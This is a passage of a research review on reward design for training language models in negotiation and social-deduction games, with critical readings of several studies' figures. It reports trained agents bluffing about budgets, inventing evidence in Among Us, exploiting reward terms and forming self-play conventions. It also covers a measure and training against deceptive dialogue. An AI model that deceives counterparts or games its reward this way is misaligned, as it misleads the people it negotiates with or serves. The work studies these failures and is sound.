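Counting wins creates a similar problem, since a player wins by gaining more than the other side. SPIRAL scores its trading game this way. *Training an Expert Negotiator* (Kolluri and Zhu, 2025), a student project, shows how misleading win rates can be. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to divide three resources with GPT-4o-mini. The reward was the policy's own share of the value available to it, with penalties for formatting errors and for failing to agree. In the last 20 games, the policy won 65% of the time and averaged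 0.41 to its opponent's 0.23. But when GPT-4o-mini played a copy of itself, the two averaged 0.47 and 0.46. The trained policy earned less than either copy, and the joint gain in its games was about a third lower. Twenty games is a small sample, and other runs went worse, so the project is weak evidence of how well such training works.

### One negotiation game under three objectives

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) compared the three rewards in Deal or No Deal, a game introduced by Lewis and colleagues in which two players negotiate how to divide books, hats and balls. After talking, each player privately submits the items it claims. If the two claims don't add up to exactly the items available, both players get zero.

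Researchers trained GPT-3.5 with a method much like STaR. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers kept the transcripts that scored above average for fine-tuning. They also paid people to play against the resulting models.

| | Own gain: before | Own gain: after | Joint gain: before | Joint gain: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in self-play | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
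| Agreement in self-play | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The highest possible averages in self-play are 7.5 for own gain and 15 for joint gain. The joint score with people peaked at 11.6, then fell before the tenth round. The agreement rates are from after the tenth round.

Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. Under the own-gain reward, the self-play score divided by the agreement rate is about 6 points per deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues also found that, in games with people, scores no longer rose with training once they excluded games without a deal. The models had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but not to bargain better.

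The joint reward helped the models find efficient deals, in which neither player could gain without the other losing. After training, 89.6% of self-play games under the joint reward ended in such a deal, compared with 46.0% under the own-gain reward. When models trained on the joint reward played with people, the figure was only 38.0%.

Training the model to outscore the other player failed. Few games had a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept games for training that ended in an agreement with a score of zero. The model then learned to claim the items the other player was supposed to get. When two copies both do this, their claims still match, so agreement rose in self-play. People claim their own share, so about 95% of preliminary games with them ended without a deal. The model didn't improve against GPT-4 either.

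This failure is only weak evidence that a difference reward removes the reason to trade. The modified selection rewarded agreement for its own sake, and Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of successful games, which let an odd strategy take over. The experiment better supports Bakhtin and colleagues' concern that self-play can produce conventions people don't share.

### Rewarding a buyer for its share of the gain

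Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer purely for its own gain. If the buyer has budget $B$, the seller has cost $C$ and they agree on price $P$, the buyer receives

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Paying the seller's cost earns 1, paying the whole budget earns 0, and so does ending without a deal. Dividing by the room for bargaining gives cheap and expensive products the same weight. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1.

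The seller's cost can also exceed the buyer's budget, in which case the buyer should walk away. The environment blocks any sale below the cost $C$, so the formula gives −1 or less for any deal the buyer does make. After the limit is applied, every such deal gets a reward of exactly −1, although Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as varying between −1 and 0.

The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a fixed copy of the same model played the seller. Liu, Chen and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty or an imitation stage. Each of the 60 iterations used 64 products from Amazon with eight negotiations each, and a negotiation lasted at most six rounds. They describe four phases of behaviour:

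1. Up to iteration 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. The untrained model had opened close to its budget. The buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose.
2. From iteration 12 to 20, its opening offers became so low that the seller often walked away. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the negotiations became longer.
3. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher, and the deal rate recovered.
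4. From iteration 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Negotiations again grew longer.

The average reward stopped rising in the second phase because it is roughly the deal rate multiplied by the buyer's share. A buyer that gets half the gain in 90% of negotiations averages 0.45, and so does one that gets three quarters of the gain in 60%.

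Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to advanced persuasion. In one example, the buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opens at $50 and goes up to $56 on its next turn. The trained model offers $10, then $25, then $30, which the seller accepts, for a reward of 0.79. The trained model's messages sound firmer, but it may just have learned which sequence of prices this seller accepts. Repeating the same offers without the messages would show how much the words contribute.

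They tested the trained buyer on 128 new products against several sellers. The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers are the seller used in training, with an extra instruction in its prompt. The table compares the trained buyer's average rewards with those of GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, in the same role.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
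| Training seller | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer did best in every row. GPT-5.4 is the most informative opponent, because the hostile sellers are the same model the buyer trained against. But the figures for the GPT-5.4 match are inconsistent. The trained buyer closed 75.0% of negotiations and failed ones earn nothing, yet its average reward and its share of the gain per deal are both listed as 0.408. Either the reward was about 0.31 or the share per deal was about 0.54. Both readings put the trained buyer well ahead of GPT-5.4.

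The effect on joint gain depended on the seller. Against the seller used in training, the trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer both closed about 92% of negotiations, so the trained buyer's higher reward came from the seller's share. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0% and the GPT-5.4 buyer 91.4%. The trained buyer still earned more than the GPT-5.4 buyer, but more of its negotiations ended with nothing for either side. A reward for own gain doesn't discourage this, because it doesn't include the seller's loss.

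### How much a failed negotiation should cost

A trainer can discourage failed negotiations by penalizing them. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The seller's reward for a deal was its own utility, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. If there was no deal, the reward was −0.3. There were also small deductions for formatting errors and long negotiations.

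The penalty reduces how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the seller can have a contract worth 0.5 for certain or hold out for one worth 0.7. Without the penalty, holding out is better when the chance of success is above 71%. With the penalty, the chance must be above 80%. The seller also never has a reason to walk away, because even the worst contract earns more than no deal. That would be a bad habit to learn for a seller who can find another buyer.

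Four Gemma 4 models with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters were trained with GRPO and tested against two buyers not used in training. With the same learning rate for all sizes, the average score rose by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate helped the smaller models most, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model then gained 0.089. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 0.601, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra at 0.504, but its score before training, 0.525, was already higher than both. Each setting had only one training run.

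Training again produced ambitious opening offers. The untrained sellers named specific terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations, while the largest model did so in 99.7% after training at the higher rate. Its opening proposals would have been worth 0.757 to it, and it settled for about 0.62. Neither this reward nor that of Liu, Chen and colleagues depends directly on the opening offer, so in both studies the policy learned this tactic from the final result alone.

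### When protocol and price share the reward

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, combined the quality of the deal with rewards for following the protocol:

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}}+0.5\,R_{\text{execution}}+0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}}+R_{\text{utility}}$$

The agents make offers through small pieces of code. The parsing term is the share of messages that contain a readable piece of code, and the execution term is the share of those pieces that run. Half of the constraints term depends on the agent never accepting a deal worse than one it rejected earlier, and the other half on it never proposing terms worse than those the other side has already turned down. Utility is the agent's share of the available gain, or zero without a deal. Each term runs from 0 to 1 before weighting. Parsing, execution and constraints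 together make up 1.5 of the 2.5 possible points, and none of the three depends on the price.

Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were first trained to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They were then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1, in games that randomly assigned them the role of buyer or seller.

Imitation training raised the models' share of the gain per deal by 15 to 40 percentage points, but in most settings they closed fewer deals. The 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 99.0%, but the seller's share fell to 40.2%, close to its original 39.4%. On most measures, the models finished the two stages within two percentage points of where they began.

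Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The policy can gain utility only by closing a deal, so training pushes it to close. That explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter seller. After reinforcement learning, its average gain (deal rate multiplied by share) was 40% of what was available. After imitation, the figure was at most 39%, even if its share had risen by the full 40 points. Closing more deals on worse terms was therefore at least as good by the measure the policy was trained on.

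The 8-billion-parameter buyer's results are harder to explain. Imitation raised its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share from 22.4% to 40.8%. Reinforcement learning then cut its share to 20.4% without raising its deal rate. Its average gain halved, from about 28% to 14% of what was available, even though the reward included that gain.

The protocol terms in the reward may explain the buyer's 0.14 loss in utility. Passing one more consistency check adds 0.25 to the reward, which outweighs that loss, and a buyer that accepts early has fewer chances to fail a check. Negotiations that exceeded the model's context length received zero reward, which may also have favoured short ones. Alternatively, the training may have worked badly. Runs with only the utility term would help distinguish these explanations.

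A tough negotiator can still close most deals. In a tournament of five models not trained for the game, Bergemann and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, as a seller, opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions. It had the largest share of the gain (77.0%) and the highest deal rate (95.6%) of any seller.

A clearer flaw in their reward was that it gave zero utility to a sale below the seller's cost, the same as walking away. When no profitable deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss against GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained against, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues used one, and their buyer's rate of over-budget offers on the test products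 fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. This supports the recommendation, although the models and roles differ.

### Bluffing and misstatement

A reward for surplus has no term for honesty, so a false claim lowers the policy's reward only if it loses the deal. In the cologne example, the trained buyer has a budget of $56 but writes, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The claim worked because the seller could profit at $30. If the cologne had cost the seller $35, a seller who believed the claim would have rejected a trade worth $21 to the two of them combined.

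Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied such claims directly. For up to six rounds, a buyer and a seller each send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. GPT-5.2 then rates how honest each agent was about its limit. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means full openness even against the agent's own interest.

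Five untrained models averaged 1.01 to 1.26 when they knew both sides' limits and the other agent didn't. In one example, a seller that could accept $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. But misleading the other side didn't give the informed agents an advantage. Informed sellers got only 28% to 42% of the available gain, and informed buyers got 32% to 37%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side started with ambitious prices and the informed side gave way.

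Reinforcement learning on the agents' own financial gain made them stronger but less honest bargainers in several training set-ups. When the buyer and the seller trained together, their play became aggressive, the results favoured the seller, and the total gain fell below its level before training. A profitable price always exists in this game and every deal realises the whole gain, so more negotiations must have failed. Both sides were rewarded only for their own gain, and nothing in the training protected the total. Repeated meetings could protect it, because a player can retaliate against a partner that cheats.

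In Liao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models sent fewer false or inconsistent messages after training, probably mostly because they made fewer mistakes. GPT-4 flagged messages that misreported the player's values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an agreement. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% under the own-gain reward and from 24% to 4% under the joint reward. Liao and colleagues conclude that mostly honest messages are a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict. But this measure includes mistakes as well as lies, and before training GPT-3.5 often invented items or forgot its own values. Contradictory claims also prevent a deal, so selecting high-scoring games for training removed them. These results therefore don't rule out that training increases strategic deception in models that already play competently.

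### A reward against deception

A trainer who wants honest negotiators can add honesty to the reward, but must first measure it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment, which looks at the effect on the listener:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

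Here $\phi$ is a list of true facts, each coded as 0 or 1, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs about them before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ messages. The bars denote the sum of the errors over all facts. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue.

Suppose a house has five features and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each, so the total error is 2.5. The score is +0.25 if the seller's four messages raise the error to 3.5, and −0.5 if they lower it to 0.5. Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading conversations.

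Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.58 to 0.74 with four other measures, such as counting false statements. In Deal or No Deal, eight untrained models scored between 0.11 and 0.48 without any instruction to deceive. Asking models to maximise their own points lowered these scores in this game, so prompting a model with a selfish goal doesn't necessarily have the same effect as training it on that goal with reinforcement learning.

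Training used a different task, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The experiments started from the base version of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested several methods, including KTO, which learns from examples labelled good or bad.

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
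| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for task reward and against deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE against deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The task reward fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. Training for honesty may not be the cause of the drop, since KTO also ended at 0.40 when it trained for the task reward alone. Imitating filtered dialogues halved the deception score with almost no loss of task reward, which suggests that a model can be considerably more honest in this task and still persuade.

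Bargaining would be a harder test of the measure as a reward, because it gives its best scores to speakers who correct the listener's beliefs. Training on it would therefore push a policy to volunteer the truth as well as to stop lying. For the cologne buyer, that could mean revealing its $56 budget and losing most of its bargaining power. The scale of Miceli-Barone and colleagues separates lying from withholding, so penalizing only scores below 2 would discourage false claims about the budget but let the buyer keep it private.

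## Rewards in hidden-role games: winning, reading others and persuading them

In a hidden-role game, a few players know each other's roles and must deceive the others to hide them, while the majority must work out who those players are from what everyone says and how everyone votes. A trainer can reward the policy for its team's win, for guessing the hidden roles correctly, or for changing what the other players do.

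### Werewolf and Avalon

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player version of Werewolf. Two werewolves, who know each other's roles, play against a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim and the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. The Witch can save one victim and poison one player per game. Each day all living players speak once and then vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The village wins when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

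If the Witch uses neither potion, three villagers and two werewolves are alive on the first day. If the village votes out a villager, it loses at once, because two werewolves then face two villagers. If it votes out a werewolf, there is another night and then a second vote among three players, which the village must also get right. With random votes, the village would win 2/5 × 1/3, or 13%, of games.

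If two villagers correctly vote for a werewolf on the first day, but the third joins the werewolves in voting for one of those two villagers, the village loses by three votes to two and all three villagers get the same reward. When the village wins, a villager who accused the wrong player gets the same reward as the Seer who found the werewolf. If a good vote raises the village's chance of winning from 30% to 40%, it takes about 170 games with that vote and 170 without it to distinguish the effect from chance.

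*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a win rate is weak evidence of why a team wins. In the study, a separate program gave untrained models a running estimate of every player's role. Over 200 matched pairs of nine-player games, the village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. But the players' moves agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. Gao and colleagues do not determine the cause.

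Avalon has no eliminations. In a five-player game, three good players face two evil ones, who know each other's identities. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on the proposal, and the members of an approved team secretly vote for the mission to succeed or fail. One fail vote is usually enough to make it fail. Evil wins after three failed missions. After three successes, evil can still win if one of its players, the Assassin, correctly names Merlin, a good player who has known from the start who is evil. Merlin must therefore guide the other good players without making this knowledge too obvious.

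The two sides rarely have equal chances of winning. In *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), untrained and specially trained players competed in mixed teams. A simple prompted player won 17.5% of its games of Werewolf on the village side and 79.0% as a werewolf. In Avalon it won 70.5% on the good side and 16.0% on the evil side. Separate baselines for each role should therefore remove a lot of noise here, although they cannot have had much effect in SPIRAL's nearly balanced games.

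### Rewarding only the win

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, used winning as the only reward in six games. In each game they trained one player, whose role varied, while untrained models with fixed weights filled the other seats. The trained player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

| Game | Average reward | Reward at the end | Other values |
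|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | | 0.38 | peak of 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | close to its start | |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | start of 0.23 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50 | peak of 0.75 |

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues conclude that winning is too sparse and noisy a signal to teach these games reliably. They see the clearest success in Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments that enact policies, and suggest that these public actions give the model better evidence. But the model's win rate of 0.63 in that game is only slightly above its average for the whole run, so it may have won that often from the beginning. Its win rate rose more in Avalon.

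The Werewolf policy may also have changed less than its curve suggests. Except for Avalon, the peaks and final values in the table are all close to multiples of 1/8, as they would be if each point averaged eight games. A policy with a constant 50% chance of winning each game would then score 7/8 or better about once in 28 updates. The Werewolf peak could then be due to chance rather than a skill that the policy learned and later lost.

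The same study shows that a reward for winning can work. When the trained player was always the Assassin in Avalon, its reward rose steadily, while the reward curves for Merlin, an ordinary good player and an ordinary evil player stayed noisy. The Assassin's win often depends on a single guess at the end, so the result is much stronger evidence that this reward can train that guess than that it can train a typical speech. The policy learned to give short, agreeable answers during the missions and to focus on naming Merlin.

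### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

A trainer can reward such guesses directly, because the game engine stores the roles. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues gave models part of a game's transcript and rewarded them for naming each player's team in Avalon or the set of werewolves in Werewolf. The table shows accuracy early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
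| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Every completed run improved, and four runs of the Werewolf task with different random seeds gained between 14.8 and 35.7 percentage points. These results are much more consistent than those from training on wins. The task is also easier, because the model answers a question with a known solution and nobody reacts to the answer, which makes it closer to solving math problems than to playing a game.

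In five-player Avalon, a model that calls every player good labels 60% of them correctly. Qwen2.5-7B started below that baseline and ended well above it, but Qwen3-4B's gain is less impressive than it looks.

DeepSeek-7B has no Avalon figures because Zhang, Zhai and colleagues call the curve in their paper a placeholder. In early runs, the model got better at spotting evil players and worse at recognising good ones, or the reverse, depending on the reward. The researchers were repeating the run with plain accuracy as the reward. That reward may hide the problem without solving it, since a model can score fairly well by calling everyone good.

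Training helped most late in the game. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 58% of the time after Avalon's first mission but only 41% after the third, so additional evidence seems to have made its judgments worse. After training, the figures were 71% and 80%. In Werewolf, training raised its score from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third.

### Rewarding influence on other players

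Good guesses don't win games unless other players act on them. In GameTalk, a reward for predicting the opponent improved the predictions but removed most of the improvement in play. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues therefore used two tasks in which they also rewarded the policy for the effect of its messages.

In One Night Werewolf, which has one night and one vote, the policy played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf wins. The Minion chose an innocent player as a target, and its reward depended on how many other players voted for that target and not for the werewolf. In the Avalon task, the policy wrote one message about a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the message and once after reading it. The reward depended mainly on whether the second vote went the way the policy wanted, with a bonus for votes that moved that way. The table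 shows the gains in percentage points from the first to the last 20 training steps.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Wins for the Minion's side | Team votes with the desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

The Avalon task is better evidence of persuasion because it measures the vote with and without the message. However, a Minion that picks its own target can score well by choosing a player whom others already suspect. This can't fully explain the result for DeepSeek-7B, whose side won far more often after training, but it could account for much of the smaller gains.

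*The Stackelberg Speaker* measures influence without playing the game to its end. A strong model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, drafts a speech, and a trained 7-billion-parameter model rewrites it. Before each speech, the strong model also writes three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not. If $u$ is the rewritten speech, the reward is

$$R(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(v_k^{+}\mid u)-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(v_k^{-}\mid u)$$

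where $v_k^{+}$ are the welcome replies, $v_k^{-}$ the unwelcome ones, and $P$ is the probability that a frozen 72-billion-parameter model gives each reply. Training used 4,000 speaking turns from Werewolf games that other models had played beforehand.

Players with rewritten speeches won more often, although winning was not part of the reward. When every villager used the rewriting model, the village won 52% of 50 games, compared with 18% without it. The village won 46% when training rewarded only the welcome replies, but penalising only the unwelcome ones did not help. In games with one human volunteer and six models, players with rewritten speeches also received fewer votes from the person (1.08 a game, compared with 1.58). The speeches grew longer during training, presumably because extra rhetoric increased the reward.

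#### Among Us: rewarding changes in belief

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a reward that depends on whether the listener ends up closer to the truth, unlike the reward in *The Stackelberg Speaker*. They trained models on a text version of Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while an imposter kills them one by one. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject someone.

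After every message, the environment asks the living crewmates whom they would vote for and records the probabilities. The speaker's reward is the change in the total probability they give to the real imposter:

$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates, $q$ is a vote for the imposter, $\tau_t^k$ is everything crewmate $k$ has seen and heard, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the speaker earns 0.6. Imposters receive the same amount with the opposite sign. A second term in the training objective, the listening loss, uses supervised learning from the known answer to raise the probability that each crewmate gives to the real imposter.

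Crewmates trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards for winning and finishing tasks. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss. Without it, reinforcement learning could even destroy a model's ability to find the imposter. A model that had first learned to listen soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability.

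The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, as the transformers behind most current language models do. Sarkar and colleagues chose it because a game can run to tens of thousands of tokens for each player. The model chose each move as a single token, without written reasoning, and its messages could have at most 20 tokens. The rewards might rank differently for a model that reasons before sending a message.

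The crewmates learned to accuse players directly and to cite evidence, some of which they made up. They learned to invent evidence because a made-up sighting gets the same reward as a real one if it makes the others suspect the right player. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of deception also compares listeners' beliefs, rather than the statements themselves, with the truth, so it counts a false statement as honest if it leads to a true belief.

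In some runs where all the crewmates learned together, they learned to win without discussing anything. They stayed silent, so only the imposter spoke, and they voted out whoever spoke. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed.

### Combining the rewards

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues put reading and influence together in complete games, with one policy playing every seat on a side. The reward was

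$$R=\lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}}+\lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}}-\lambda_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}}-\lambda_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}$$

For a list of suspects, the reading score is twice the number of correct names, divided by the sum of the number of names listed and the number of real werewolves. A player who lists four suspects, including both werewolves, scores 4/6. The influence score measures whether others act as the speaker intended. The auxiliary term rewards events such as voting out a werewolf or protecting a teammate, and the penalties apply to invalid answers and revealing secret information. The trainer recorded wins but did not reward them.

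The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. The trained village side in nine-player Werewolf then played 100 games against each of nine models playing as the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

These are the largest gains in the study, but they don't show that rewarding social skills works better than rewarding wins. The village wins by voting out werewolves, and both the influence score and the auxiliary term reward it for doing this, which means the policy was still rewarded for progress towards a win. The policy also controlled the whole village side, whereas the failed experiments with the win reward trained one player among untrained teammates. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues mention that rewarding the win was also unstable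 in preliminary runs of the new set-up, but they give no figures.

When one policy controls all the villagers, it can also influence them more easily, because the players who follow its advice are copies of it. The copies might develop a private convention, as the silent crewmates did in Among Us. Testing against new werewolves would not reveal this, because the villagers would still be copies of each other.

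A separate experiment that changed only the prompts gives a better reason to combine the two skills. Untrained Qwen3-4B villagers won 21% of their games. They won only 12% when the prompt told them to plan their influence on others, 30% when it told them to keep track of roles, and 34% when it told them to do both. A persuasive villager who suspects the wrong player can do more harm than a quiet one. But the other four models did not get worse when told only to plan their influence.

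#### The human ratings

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also had raters score complete nine-player games from 1 to 5. The raters saw everyone's roles and the villagers' private beliefs, but were not told whether the villagers were trained.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading others | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
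| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

Training improved scores on every measure, though the difference in human-like play could be due to chance. Every average score was still below the middle of the scale, and the trained villagers still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

It is unclear how many of the 178 ratings came from people. The paper attributes them all to invited human participants, but it also describes 74 matched pairs of games as a "scalable evaluation". It repeats the analysis without the games in which the evaluator overlapped with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the opponents, which suggests that a language model rated at least some games. If a model rated both games in all 74 pairs, only 30 ratings came from people.

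### A reward for winning that worked

He and colleagues got a very different result when they used winning as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two word games, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from the other four. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that everyone is trying to guess.

The model first learned to imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, from their turns in the 292 episodes they won. Each had played 54 episodes of every game. In the reinforcement stage, the model took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. Each update used 36 deals, which are fixed assignments of roles and seats, and each deal was played eight times. As in GRPO, the trainer compared the eight results for each deal and applied each game's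 advantage to all the model's turns in that game. After 180 updates, the model had trained on about 52,000 games.

For the tests, the model played every seat on its side against Gemma-3-27B. The table shows its win rate over 360 games.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
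| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |

GPT-5-mini won 64.4% of the same games. A strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's win rate to only 41.7%. A second full training run reached 81.4%, and ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A reward for winning can therefore produce reliable learning in hidden-role games.

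#### Why the two studies may differ

Part of the difference probably comes from measurement. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tracked one trained player among untrained teammates, while He and colleagues trained one seat but tested a whole team of trained players. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the rewriting model raised the village's win rate by 34 percentage points when the whole team used it, but by only 5 in mixed teams. The opponents also differed between those two tests, so team composition may not explain the entire gap.

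The imitation stage is the most likely cause of a real difference in learning. It accounts for 23 of the 48 points that Qwen3-4B gained, and it improved the policy's teammates during reinforcement learning. When teammates vote sensibly, a good speech is more likely to lead to a win. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *One Model, All Roles*. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf alone, with one model in every seat and a reward for the winning side, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Training failed unless they began with imitation of expert human play, used GPT-5 to withhold credit from unnatural or badly formatted speeches, and stopped early. One side always wins in self-play, so without such a filter, training makes the winning side's speeches more likely even when the game is nonsensical. But Jiang and colleagues don't report removing these measures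 one at a time.

Training can also undo a good start, as it did in Among Us. The KL penalty may explain why He and colleagues avoided this. Their penalty kept the policy close to the imitation model, whereas the one in Sarkar and colleagues' published formula keeps it close to the original model, which could not identify imposters.

Replaying the same deal keeps the luck of the role out of the comparison. Suppose the policy wins 20% of its games as a villager and 80% as a werewolf, and plays each side half the time. If the trainer compares all games with one average, the side alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the results. Comparing eight plays of one deal removes that variance, though the conversations still differ from the first speech onward. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also used GRPO, but they describe the games in a group as sharing "the same or comparable" conditions, so one group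 may have included different roles.

The opponent and the number of games are less convincing explanations. When He and colleagues used self-play instead, the model improved just as fast for the first 40 updates without ever playing against Gemma-3-27B. Jiang and colleagues succeeded with a single game. Repeating He and colleagues' training without imitation, or with mixed deals in each group, would show which of their choices matters most.

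### Coordinated votes and copied speeches

He and colleagues also examined how Qwen3-4B's play changed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the speeches without being told which version had produced them, and had to support each label with an exact quotation. The speech percentages below cover six games, three of which Qwen3-4B had not trained on.

| | Untrained | Imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
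|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's votes that hit a hidden player (trained games) | 41% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| Majority's speeches that call for a vote on someone | 2% | 8% | 32% | 14% |
| Speeches that nearly copy an earlier one | 19% | 19% | 43% | 24% |
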